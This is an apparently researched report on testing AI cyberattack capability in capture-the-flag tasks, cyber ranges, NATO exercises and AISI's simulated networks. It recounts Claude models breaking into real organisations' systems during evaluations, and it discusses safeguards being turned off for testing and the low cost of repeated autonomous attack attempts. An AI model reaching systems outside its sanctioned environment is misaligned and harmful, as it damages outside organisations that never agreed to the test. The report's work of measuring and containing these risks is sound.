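# Testing AI-assisted cyberattack capability in exercises, ranges and other controlled settings

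## What it means to test an attack safely

A controlled test of cyberattack capability is a trial attack on computers set aside for the purpose, run to train people or to find out what an attacker could do. Militaries and banks have long run such trials with human attackers, but in recent years the attacker has often been an AI model or a person working with one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, as it noted in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and runs some of them against simulated company networks. AI companies test their own models before release. In November 2026 NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn brought AI agents into its Crossed Swords exercise, as Kovacs reported in *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026).

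Governments have reason to like such tests, because a real attack is a crime or a hostile act, while a simulated one appears to have no consequences. Katy Harrington, a fellow at the London defence think tank RUSI, argued in its 2026 essay *Cyber Exercises and Capture the Flag Competitions as UK Policy Tools* that competitions and exercises are among the rare places where people can try out AI-enabled cyber work "without strategic risk". There are two reasons to examine that claim closely. The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 began in a test, and people use the word "test" for anything from a puzzle on one machine to an attack on a working bank.

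### The stages of an intrusion

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, divides most attacks into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers information about the target and looks for weaknesses. In delivery, they get into a position to exploit a weakness, and in breach they exploit it to gain unauthorised access. In the affect stage, they do what they came to do, such as stealing information or stopping a business from working. The breach often gives the attacker only a foothold, which is access to one machine inside the target network. From there they explore the network and widen their access, usually while trying not to set off its monitoring, and may repeat earlier stages. The weakness can be a user's mistake, a careless setting, a known flaw that nobody has repaired, or a zero-day, which is a software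 flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

AI can enter this sequence in two ways. In an AI-assisted operation, people decide and act with help from an AI system, which might write code for them or sort through data they have collected. In an autonomous operation, somebody gives a goal to an AI agent, a model that can run commands and read the results, and the agent chooses and carries out the steps. Evidence about one does not fully apply to the other. When an assisted team does well, the result reflects the people and their funding as well as the model. Harrington observed that some teams in international competitions avoid AI while others organize all their work around it, and that better-funded teams can buy more of it. An autonomous test removes the human contribution, but it does not show how much more a skilled operator could have done with the same model.

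### Five settings, from puzzle to live network

The least realistic setting is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that the attacker solves by recovering a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The target is fictional and often has very few machines. Harrington warned against mistaking such puzzles for professional training, because some are deliberately artificial and some contests reward speed over discipline.

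Testing a model on an artificial puzzle can still harm outsiders if the puzzle is not isolated from real systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while working on capture-the-flag tasks. It later found a fourth incident. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious of the first three cases, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and the model got into a database holding several hundred rows of that company's data.

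A cyber range is a larger setting, an isolated network of computers built so that people can attack it without touching anyone else's systems. The attacker has to move from machine to machine, as in a real intrusion. The builders usually make this possible by laying a planted route, a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find. Everything under attack belongs to the builders, so outsiders are exposed only if the isolation fails. An AI agent makes that failure more serious than it once was. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that a capable agent is a substantial threat even in an environment that holds no sensitive information.

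A live-fire exercise is a scheduled event in which human teams attack and defend a cyber range in real time. The attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team. At Locked Shields, the largest such event, 16 teams spent two days in April 2026 defending the simulated infrastructure of an invented country against about 8,000 attacks, according to CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). The exercise adds an active defender, a person or program that watches for attacks during the test and responds to them, which a range alone may lack. The attacks damage simulated power grids and telephone networks, but the teams take part remotely from their own countries, so the organisers have to keep the exercise separate from the participants' ordinary systems.

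Some tests use real software in a laboratory instead of an invented target. The testers attack their own copy of a product that people use, such as a phone or a database. *FrontierCyber*, a set of tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, works this way. Irregular fixes the objective but plants no weaknesses and does not tell the model where to look. Early runs turned up previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is now reporting to the manufacturers. The test copy is expendable, but until a manufacturer repairs such a flaw, a leak from the laboratory could put every user of the product at risk.

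The most realistic setting is a live network, attacked with the owner's permission. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out European financial authorities' common procedure for such tests. A hired red team attacks the systems a bank is using to run its business. A small control group inside the bank knows about the test, but the bank's defenders do not. The ECB warns that a test can crash systems, interrupt services, and cause data to be lost, altered or disclosed. The bank accepts these risks for itself, but its customers, who would also suffer from an outage, usually don't know about the test.

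This order ranks the settings by how real the target is, but a setting with a more real target can be less realistic in other ways. For example, a laboratory test may use a real phone with nobody watching it for signs of attack, while a live-fire exercise set in a fictional country has people watching for those signs.

### Harm to outsiders and trouble between states

Tests in these settings carry two kinds of risk. Real-world risk is the chance that a test harms people or systems outside it. Strategic risk is the chance that a test reveals or spreads an attack capability, or that another state sees the test as a threat. Two hypothetical cases show that either risk can be present without the other.

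A test can carry strategic risk even when it carries almost no real-world risk. Suppose a defence ministry builds a cyber range that copies the signalling system of a neighbouring country's railways, cuts the range off from every other network, and has an AI agent stop the simulated trains. No real train is in danger. But if the ministry shows the result to visiting officers, or if one of the engineers talks, the neighbour will learn that somebody has rehearsed an attack on its railways and may conclude that an attack is planned.

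Suppose a supermarket chain lets a security firm run a widely sold AI tool against its live ordering system. The tool crashes the system, and several hundred small suppliers who knew nothing of the test lose a day's orders. The test carries considerable real-world risk but almost no strategic risk, because governments learn nothing from the use of a tool that anyone can buy, and no state feels threatened by a company testing its own systems.

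The first case is more plausible than it may sound, because states hold exercises partly to be seen. CFR's *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises* describes them as a way to demonstrate capability as well as to train. *Options for Signalling Cyber Deterrence Using Cyber Capabilities*, by the Finnish officer and researcher Keinonen, lists disclosing selected capabilities in simulations with no real-life connection as one way a state can show its cyber power. Harrington, in the same essay that promises tests without strategic risk, says large exercises signal how mature a country's capability is and how willing it is to cooperate. She is thinking of allies, but a display that reassures an ally can alarm a rival who is also watching, and the organisers don't control how the rival interprets it. Her claim about risk is easier to defend as a comparison, because an exercise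 carries some strategic risk but is much less provocative than an operation on somebody's network.

The other strategic risk is that a test may reveal secrets. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that defenders can often make an attack tool useless with one or a few simple changes. A state that reveals too much about a tool may therefore lose it, and may also arm others. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that specially developed tools usually become common property once somebody discovers their use, sometimes within days. The harm depends on what leaks. Lohn notes that states already estimate the general skill of each other's hacking teams without knowing their particular tools. News that a model did well on a simulated network adds a little to such an estimate, but leaking a working zero-day from the same test would be far more serious.

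The two risks can also occur together. Lohn argues that more attacks, with less human control over them, raise the chance of accidental escalation between states. He is writing about real operations, but a government's AI agent that strayed from a test into a foreign network would look like one to the people who found it.

### Capability and operational performance

A safe test may still be uninformative, or measure something other than what its readers suppose. Most published tests of AI models measure capability, which is what a system can do when its users set it up well. Readers are often more interested in operational performance, which is how well an attacker reaches a real objective against a real target, including how well the attacker avoids detection and copes with defenders.

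A good score can overstate operational performance because the target is easier than a real one. When testers plant a route through the target, a way through certainly exists, which no real attacker can count on. Irregular adds that if specialists have already described the weaknesses in public, a model may partly be recalling a solution from its training data. AISI's ranges start at first access to the network, so they leave out much of the work that comes before. AISI also states that its ranges lack active defenders and that models are not penalised for setting off alerts. An attacker who doesn't need to avoid detection has a much simpler job. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, criticised the field's evaluations more generally as ad hoc, with no systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack, and proposed judging models across the whole attack chain.

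Some real targets may be no harder to attack than a range. In Anthropic's July account, the models got into real companies by basic means such as weak passwords, and the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed. A test without defenders may fairly represent a poorly defended company. Such tests most overstate what the models can do against the well-guarded networks that matter most to states.

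Tests can also understate a model's capability because of the way testers run it. One cause is the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). This budget serves as a measure of the computing effort allowed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose with the logarithm of computing effort, with no plateau. Going from one million tokens to ten million helps about as much as going from ten million to a hundred million. A score at a given budget is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and the budgets in published tests are small by the standards of a serious attacker. An attempt with 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

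Poor setup has the same effect. A model does better with suitable tools and instructions, and finding them takes work. AISI acknowledged that it had not done this work for the freely downloadable models it tested, and that it had probably underestimated them slightly. When a model stalls halfway through a range, AISI also cannot tell from its progress alone whether the next step was too difficult or the model had lost track of a long plan.

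Refusals can also hide capability. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, occasionally declined AISI's tasks, and counting those refusals as failures could have understated its skill. Testers therefore often turn off some or all of the safeguards, such as refusals and filters, that the public version of a model has. In its July incidents, for example, Anthropic had switched off the filters and the usual monitoring for misuse but left the models' safety training in place.

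Anthropic defends the practice as the way to measure what the underlying model can do, and adds that it is safe only if the testers have properly contained the test. A larger budget and missing safeguards give a more accurate picture of capability, and real targets give a more accurate picture of operational performance, but each of these also makes a mistake more harmful. Each test should therefore be judged separately on how safe it was and what it showed, because it may do well on one and badly on the other.

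## NATO's Crossed Swords and Locked Shields exercises

NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn holds two technical exercises a year. Locked Shields trains people to defend networks under attack, while Crossed Swords trains people to carry out attacks and officers to command them. Both have human opponents, unlike AISI's simulated company networks, and in 2025 participants in Crossed Swords tried out AI as a planning aid. Such exercises might therefore show how much AI helps an attacker when human defenders are responding. But the organisers designed both for teaching, and many of the choices that make them good training also make their results hard to interpret.

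### How Locked Shields works

Locked Shields grew out of an exercise that Estonia and Sweden held in 2008. In April 2026, more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, according to CCDCOE. Each blue team played a rapid reaction force helping Berylia, a fictional ally. The teams had to protect the country's power and telephone networks, as well as military systems and an election system that the organisers added that year.

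*Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024) describes the set-up. Ottis, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, has been one of the organisers throughout the series. The range for the 2024 edition had about 5,000 devices. Most were virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger one, but some parts of the power, water, air defence and satellite systems were real hardware. The red team gathers in Tallinn with the organisers, and everyone reaches the range over an encrypted link. Of the three supporting teams, the green team builds and maintains the range, the yellow team tracks the overall situation, and the white team runs the scenario, plays the press, poses legal problems and does the scoring.

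The blue teams all start from the same conditions. They may not attack back. They also may not disconnect a system to protect it, because they have to keep providing services. The red team may use any type of attack but follows a campaign plan, written in advance, that sets its objectives and their timing.

To score the teams, software checks whether each service is available, and a group playing ordinary users checks that it works properly. The red team reports when it has stolen a hidden flag or altered something, for example by defacing a website. Judges give separate marks for written reports, dealings with the press, answers to legal problems and forensic tasks. They explain their marks so that teams can improve during the exercise.

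These rules make Locked Shields a fairly good comparison of defenders. Every team defends the same network against the same campaign over the same two days, so a large gap in scores probably reflects a difference between the teams. The total score is harder to interpret because it combines technical defence with law and public relations. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) lists a joint German and Singaporean team first among that year's three highest scorers, but that team was not necessarily the best at keeping intruders out.

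The results show much less about the attackers. The organisers counted about 8,000 attacks in both 2024 and 2026, but this figure measures the defenders' workload rather than how many attacks succeeded. The red team also keeps to a timetable, so the results cannot show what it would have achieved by following up its best openings.

### How Crossed Swords works

Crossed Swords helps to supply the skilled attackers that Locked Shields needs every year. Many of its trainees later join the Locked Shields red team, according to CERT.LV's *Exercise Crossed Swords reached new levels of multinational and interdisciplinary cooperation* (2020). CERT.LV, Latvia's national cyber incident response team, has organised Crossed Swords jointly with CCDCOE. The exercise began as a technical workshop. By 2023, it also trained commanders, dealt with legal questions and combined cyber operations with physical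 ones, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. CCDCOE's director, Tõnis Saar, said in Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) that "we need to adopt a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities".

*Crossed Swords*, by Blumbergs, Ottis and Vaarandi, gives the fullest public description of the exercise and covers the editions up to 2019. The trainees fight for Berylia against Crimsonia, a larger neighbour that has attacked it. About fifty of them formed the red team, which had a cyber commander and five sub-teams with different specialities. One sub-team, made up of soldiers and police officers, carried out physical raids, and another analysed the phones and computers they brought back. Legal advisers worked at every level of command and had to judge, for instance, whether an operation would affect a neutral country. The targets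 were about 200 virtual machines and several physical systems, including power-grid controls, drones, an alarm system and a model railway's control station.

By 2025 Crossed Swords had grown to about 240 participants from 40 nations, according to *Exercise Crossed Swords*, a presentation by the exercise's director and deputy director, Dall and Hladky. The exercise had two cyber headquarters, several kinds of attacking unit, and specialists who hunted for intruders and investigated break-ins.

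The organisers of Crossed Swords checked whether the red team had reached its mission objectives, and it had reached all of them in only one edition. Blumbergs and colleagues describe no points table like the one at Locked Shields. The organisers deliberately set more technical tasks than anyone could finish in three days to make commanders choose between them, so missing some objectives doesn't mean the teams were weak. Lauri Luht, then in charge of technical exercises at the centre, said in 2020 that nobody expected trainees to succeed completely and that the main lesson was how to coordinate the different specialities.

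The organisers also helped the attackers through a liaison officer with each sub-team, who could give small hints if the sub-team was wasting time on a decoy or straying too far from the scenario. The organisers directly controlled the opposing blue team, which had at most four people. Its members played both the enemy's staff and its defenders. When the red team sent them a deceptive email, they judged how convincing it was and then decided whether to let the attackers in.

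A yellow team monitored the range and showed the attackers, on four large screens, which of their attacks a defender would have noticed. In a survey after the 2017 edition, most trainees said they looked at the screens about every 45 minutes. Most also agreed that they had learned more about how their actions could be detected and had tried to be stealthier. This feedback is excellent for teaching, but real intruders don't get it, so a trainee's success on the range overstates how well the same person would stay hidden elsewhere.

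Crossed Swords takes place on a range, which removes most of the danger to outsiders, but Blumbergs and colleagues mention two features that went beyond a sealed simulation. One target was a set of base stations, provided by a Latvian mobile operator, that were connected to the actual mobile network. The paper does not describe how the organisers kept ordinary customers out of the exercise. The trainees also studied real weaknesses in a widely used type of industrial control equipment and developed attacks on them with instructors' guidance. They could not have practised on their own organisations' equipment because it was in daily use. Isolating the range protected other people's equipment during the exercise, but it could not prevent fifty people from leaving with knowledge of the weaknesses and attacks.

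### From planning aid to AI agents

Dall and Hladky describe the AI experiment at Crossed Swords 2025 as an initial trial, run on the organisers' own server with limited computing power, freely available software and openly downloadable language models. The staff in training planned their operation first without AI and then with it. They could question a model that searched the exercise's documents and NATO's planning manuals for relevant passages before it answered. All the material was unclassified, and because the model ran on their own server, the organisers sent nothing to an outside company.

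According to the presentation, work that would have taken several hours took seconds, but writing a useful request requires knowledge of the subject, and only an expert can tell whether the answer is correct and what it omits. These claims are plausible, but the presentation contains no measurements of time or quality. The staff had already worked through the problem once before using the model, and people plan faster the second time. If half of them had started with the AI and half without, the organisers could have separated the effect of the AI from that of practice. The comparison should also include the time spent checking the model's answers, since a plan produced in seconds may need an hour's review.

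Crossed Swords 2026 ran from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries (Teige, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*, 2026). Participants used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving vetted security workers access to its cyber models, to build, deploy and evaluate AI agents for cyber operations, according to *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (Fox and Lion, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI helped them.

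OpenAI introduced two levels of access to Daybreak in August 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models for more advanced tasks, such as finding flaws and confirming that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI presents the programme as a service for defenders, while Kovacs described Crossed Swords as training for offensive operations. The two descriptions need not conflict, since defenders also have to test attacks. It would help to know which level the participants used, but Fox and Lion do not report it.

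That report also gives no results. It does not state how many agents the participants built, which tasks the agents attempted, how often they succeeded, or how the participants evaluated them. CCDCOE does not appear to have published any findings either. Its news list for the previous year, 2025, has one item on a technical test before Crossed Swords and one on the exercise's opening, but none on the outcome.

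Fox and Lion's report does give figures for other uses of AI. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month of OpenAI's cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That figure covers the alliance's core institutions in general and measures how much they used the models, not how well the models worked. A more informative result comes from a European review, in which two EU cyber bodies examined 27 software projects with several AI models. The software's maintainers confirmed 95% of 88 suspected flaws as genuine. That review covered source code, where maintainers can check each suspected flaw without time pressure. Judging an agent during a multinational exercise is harder, but someone could at least have counted the objectives it reached.

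Two details would matter a great deal in interpreting the 2026 exercise. Fox and Lion says the exercise emphasised "human oversight", and the first detail is what that meant in practice. If an officer approved every step, this was an AI-assisted operation whose outcome depended partly on the officer, but if people only watched and could intervene, it was closer to an autonomous one. The second detail is how the agents reached their models. OpenAI normally runs its models on its own servers, so unless it made a special arrangement, the agents needed a connection out of the range. Such a connection can be narrow and well guarded, but the organisers have to set it up correctly, and Anthropic's incidents began with a connection that nobody had meant to leave open.

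The 2026 Locked Shields exercise also included AI. CCDCOE says industry partners helped integrate it across key parts of the exercise, and Defence Industry Europe's *NATO joins Norway and Iceland for world's largest live-fire cyber defence exercise* reports that NATO saw the event as an opportunity to test new tools, including AI. Neither account explains what the tools did.

### Two studies that used exercises as material

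*Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, published by Sarjakivi in February 2026, compared defence plans written by an AI agent with plans that experts had made for Locked Shields 2025. Sarjakivi led the Finnish blue team that won the exercise in 2022. The study looked at two decisions that a blue team leader has to make early on: which systems to protect first, and how to divide people and resources among them.

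Locked Shields suits this kind of study because 17 blue teams received the same scenario and operation order, the document that sets out a team's mission. Comparing their plans shows how much experts disagree, which gives a fairer standard for judging the AI. With only one expert plan, a researcher couldn't tell whether the AI had made a mistake or merely chosen differently.

Sarjakivi concluded that a properly designed agent, given the right background information, can greatly speed up a leader's planning decisions, but that people still have to work with it in complicated situations. The study compared the AI's plan only with experts' plans, so it does not show whether a blue team that followed the AI's plan would have kept more services running. The experts' plans were also an imperfect measure of good planning, since some of those 17 teams finished well below others. A follow-up study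 could check whether the AI's choices resembled those of the teams that scored well. The study also covers only defence, so it is not evidence that the agent could help an attacker break in.

In the other study, *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) at a cyber test centre of the Singapore Armed Forces sought to reduce the work of preparing exercises. Experts needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack scenarios for CIDeX 2025, a three-day exercise in defending critical infrastructure. The AEGIS system uses language models to help prepare such scenarios, and its developers say it cuts the work from months to days. They tried it at CIDeX on a network of 46 machines to see whether its scenarios gave defenders as good an exercise as those written by people.

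To find out, they gave the defenders a 12-question questionnaire about how much they felt they had learned, how engaged they were, how believable the attack seemed and how challenging it was. They checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, a statistical method that shows whether questions meant to measure the same thing get similar answers. Their questionnaire improved on the only earlier published one they knew of for such exercises, which had just one question on learning and one on realism. The defenders gave AEGIS's scenarios and the human ones comparable ratings on all four aspects.

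"Comparable" is a weaker finding than it may seem, because the survey could have missed a real difference if too few defenders answered. The survey also measured what people felt they had learned, which people often judge poorly. This is an old problem in the field. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis on both NATO exercises, observed that the evidence for what participants learn is often anecdotal and that nobody has validated it.

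Most importantly, the questionnaire was designed to measure the quality of training, not the strength of an attack. Defenders can find an attack believable and challenging even if they stop it early, and they may learn nothing from a devastating attack that they never notice. AEGIS also had full access to the network while it prepared the scenarios, which is reasonable when building an exercise but would give a real intruder an enormous advantage. Its success at CIDeX is therefore evidence that AI can save exercise planners a great deal of work, but weak evidence of what an outsider could do with the same models.

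### Training and measurement pull apart

An exercise has advantages over a test in which a model works alone on a range. The defenders are people who can change their minds and try something unexpected, and everyone is short of time. A commander has to decide whether to trust an agent's report, and a legal adviser may have minutes to consider an action that the agent proposed in seconds. Such problems arise only when people and AI systems work together, and they may matter as much to a military as the model's skill. Exercises also produce good records. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger, researchers at ETH Zurich writing for CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, pointed out that organisers can log what each team does in a virtual environment and analyse it afterwards.

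A single exercise can show that something is possible. If an agent ignored an order, attacked the wrong machine or gave its commander a false report, that would be worth knowing even if it happened only once. A single exercise is much less suited to showing how often something happens or how much AI contributed to a team's success, because both require repetition and comparison.

Crossed Swords provides little basis for measuring how much AI agents help attackers. Blumbergs and colleagues describe an exercise with one red team and one run each year, in which the scenario and targets changed between editions. If the attackers did better in 2026 than in 2025, the cause might have been the AI agents, but it might equally have been easier targets, more experienced people or more generous hints. No second red team did the same job without AI, and with a single result a year, no statistical method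 can separate these causes.

Locked Shields has more teams, so it could in principle measure how much AI helps defenders. The organisers could give an AI tool to half of the 16 blue teams, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' scores. Random selection matters because teams that bring their own AI tools are likely to have more money and experience, and might have won anyway. With only eight teams in each group, the standard formula for comparing two groups gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one and a half times as large as the usual spread in scores between teams. A smaller benefit would probably go unnoticed, though it might still be well worth having.

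The same approach would not measure how much AI helps attackers, because the Locked Shields red team follows a script. The script makes the comparison of defenders fair. If the attackers could concentrate on whichever team looked weakest, the scores would partly reflect which team they chose to attack. To measure the attackers, the organisers would have to let them choose their own targets and timing, and the defenders' scores would then no longer be comparable.

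The aims of teaching and measuring also conflict in everyday decisions. A good instructor gives a stuck team a hint instead of just recording that it got stuck, as an examiner would. An instructor also explains a low mark at once so that the team can do better in the afternoon, which changes what the afternoon's score means. NATO CCDCOE says that scores help to measure and motivate performance, while the ultimate goal is stronger and more cooperative defence. Smeets and Achberger give an example of the conflict from early editions of Locked Shields, when teams could earn extra points for helping one another. The organisers found no meaningful way to measure cooperation and could not reconcile it with a contest that had to have a winner.

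Smeets and Achberger's deeper objection is that exercises misrepresent how long cyber operations take. Exercises rarely last more than a few days, while a serious operation can take months to prepare, and months more may pass between the first break-in and the damage. Much of what states do to one another in cyberspace consists of campaigns that last for years and never reach the level of an armed attack. Exercises instead tend to present a burst of destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, after which the organisers announce a winner. Smeets and Achberger fear that this will give officials the wrong idea of what cyber operations can achieve.

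Their point applies especially to AI, though they were not writing about it. Speed is one of the most obvious advantages an AI agent can offer, and it matters most when everyone has only two or three days. In a year-long operation, saving an afternoon matters less than remaining unnoticed. An exercise could therefore make AI look more useful to an attacker than it would be in a long campaign. It could also understate AI's usefulness, because a short event cannot test whether an agent can watch a network for months, a task that tires human operators.

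Measuring how much AI helps human attackers would require a controlled trial. Researchers would randomly assign people with similar skills to work with or without AI, and give everyone the same target, time and defenders. Judges who did not know who had used AI would count the objectives reached and the alarms set off. The experiment at Crossed Swords 2025 partly followed this design because it included work both with and without AI, but it dealt with planning, the order was not random, and no measurements were published. Neither Dall and Hladky's presentation nor Fox and Lion's report on the 2026 edition describes such a trial on attack tasks, so the two exercises provide no figure for how much more a human attacker achieves with AI.

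Exercises are hard to repeat partly because they take so much money and labour. Smeets and Achberger cite an American plan for a global cyber training environment that would cost roughly $1 billion, and the Singaporean experts spent 30 person-months on only two scenarios. If systems such as AEGIS really reduce that work to days, organisers could run the same exercise several times with different groups. Publishing more of what they already record would take even less money and labour. Locked Shields is unclassified, and Ottis says that academics can get limited access to it. The research questions he listed in 2024 include how exercises differ from real operations.

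## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

A cyber range on which a model works alone is much easier to repeat than an exercise such as Crossed Swords, which takes place once a year with different people and targets each time. Testers can reset the machines, start the model again with the same instructions, and later put a newer model through the same test. AISI has used repeated tests like these to track how quickly autonomous operations are improving. Between March and December 2026 it published results from three ranges. The Last Ones and Zero Energy simulate company networks, and Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

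AISI already had a large set of capture-the-flag tasks, but each one tests a single skill, and they were becoming too easy. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows the same problem with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, solving almost all of the longest puzzles even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per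 puzzle. When AISI lifted that limit, success rates rose so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon.

### How the ranges keep score

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sub-networks. The model starts with a foothold, from which a planted route of 32 steps leads to a protected internal database. The model solves the range by stealing the data in that database. The steps form nine larger milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study that reused AISI's data. A brochure from the American security company SpecterOps (2026) quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in the March 2026 study.

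Counting completed steps gives partial credit, which was essential at first. No model finished The Last Ones before April 2026, so pass-or-fail scoring would have given a model that completed two steps the same zero as one that completed twenty.

Each attempt has a budget of up to 100 million tokens. A model cannot hold that much text at once, so the software that runs it condenses the earlier part of the record as the attempt goes on. Because a model's choices vary between attempts, AISI repeats the test, usually between five and fifteen times, and publishes the average number of steps along with the best and worst attempts.

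An occasional success matters more if the attacker can try again. Suppose a model solves a range in three of ten attempts, and each new attempt independently has a 30% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is then about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). An attacker whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying, but if the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. AISI's early ranges did not penalise alerts, so which figure applies can't be determined from the scores alone.

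### How long a human expert would need

AISI estimates how long a human expert would take to complete the range, to help readers interpret the step counts. Its estimate for The Last Ones rose from 14 hours in March 2026 to 20 hours in April, and it used 20 again in its later study of open-weight models. The range had 32 steps in all three accounts, and AISI gives no reason for the change in either later account. It may have consulted different experts or altered the machines.

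Both figures are estimates, not timings of a person who completed the range. AISI's times for its puzzles are also partly estimates. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks, relied on experts' guesses for the others, and warns that different experts might have been faster or slower. The Last Ones would probably take a specialist about two or three working days. The uncertainty affects any claim that a model did a certain number of hours of human work, but not comparisons between models, because they all faced the same 32 steps.

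The March estimate also implies that some steps take much longer than others. The best single attempt in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert roughly 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full route. An expert would therefore average about 16 minutes on each of those 22 steps and 48 minutes on each of the remaining ten. A model that gains five steps near the end of the route has improved much more than one that gains five at the beginning.

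### What a larger token budget buys

In the March study, each new generation of models completed more steps of The Last Ones, on average, than the one before it when given the same budget of 10 million tokens. The average rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. AISI stressed that this gain requires no particular technical skill from the operator. The operator does need to be able to pay for the extra tokens.

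Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's April results, 16 with 100 million, so a tenfold increase in tokens added about six steps. If that trend continued, a billion tokens would raise the average to about 22. An attempt of that size would cost about $850 at the price AISI gave for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with 100 million tokens, so on this range switching to it raised the average by roughly as much as a tenfold increase in spending on Opus 4.6 would.

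That calculation goes beyond what AISI tested, and progress might slow because the later steps are longer. But AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million limit and expected further gains beyond it.

### The spring of 2026 and the puzzle of Cooling Tower

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, as many as the best single attempt in the study published a month earlier. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access, but AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

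In May AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per checkpoint, luck could account for some of the difference between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. AISI nevertheless took the newer one's results as a reminder that capability can jump without a new product release. This is a problem for anyone who tests models before release, because the version that reaches the public may be more capable than the one they tested.

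The newer checkpoint was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range has only seven steps, but in the March study even the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 and never got past the third. Mythos Preview's first version had also failed to complete it. Those earlier results could easily have suggested that models were getting better at attacking office networks but were still poor at attacking factories and power stations.

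AISI warned against that conclusion in April. An industrial site has ordinary computers as well as operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. An attacker on Cooling Tower has to get through ordinary computers before reaching the industrial equipment, and Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary ones. Because the steps come in a fixed sequence, it never attempted the industrial steps, and its score provides almost no information about how it would have handled them.

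The result in May partly answered that question, because a model must get through the industrial part to complete the range. But the model did this on one simulated site, which had a planted attack route and no defenders. The published scores do not include where the other seven attempts ended, so it is unclear from them whether the industrial steps were harder than the rest. AISI could find out by starting some attempts past the ordinary computers, with access to the control equipment already provided.

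### Cheaper models a few months behind

The best results on The Last Ones came from closed models, which people can use only through services that the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it after release. Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up to prepare.

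AISI estimated this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026 and was the strongest open-weight model at the time of testing. On AISI's puzzles it matched the best closed models of four months earlier. On The Last Ones it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

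DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, falling short of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for cyber work. The four-to-seven-month estimate therefore applies only to the best open-weight model. AISI also treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the puzzles because it has few ranges and many puzzles.

The differences in price are larger than the differences in time. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. One of those attempts might succeed if V4-Pro failed at random, but repetition would help little if the model always stopped at a step that was too difficult for it.

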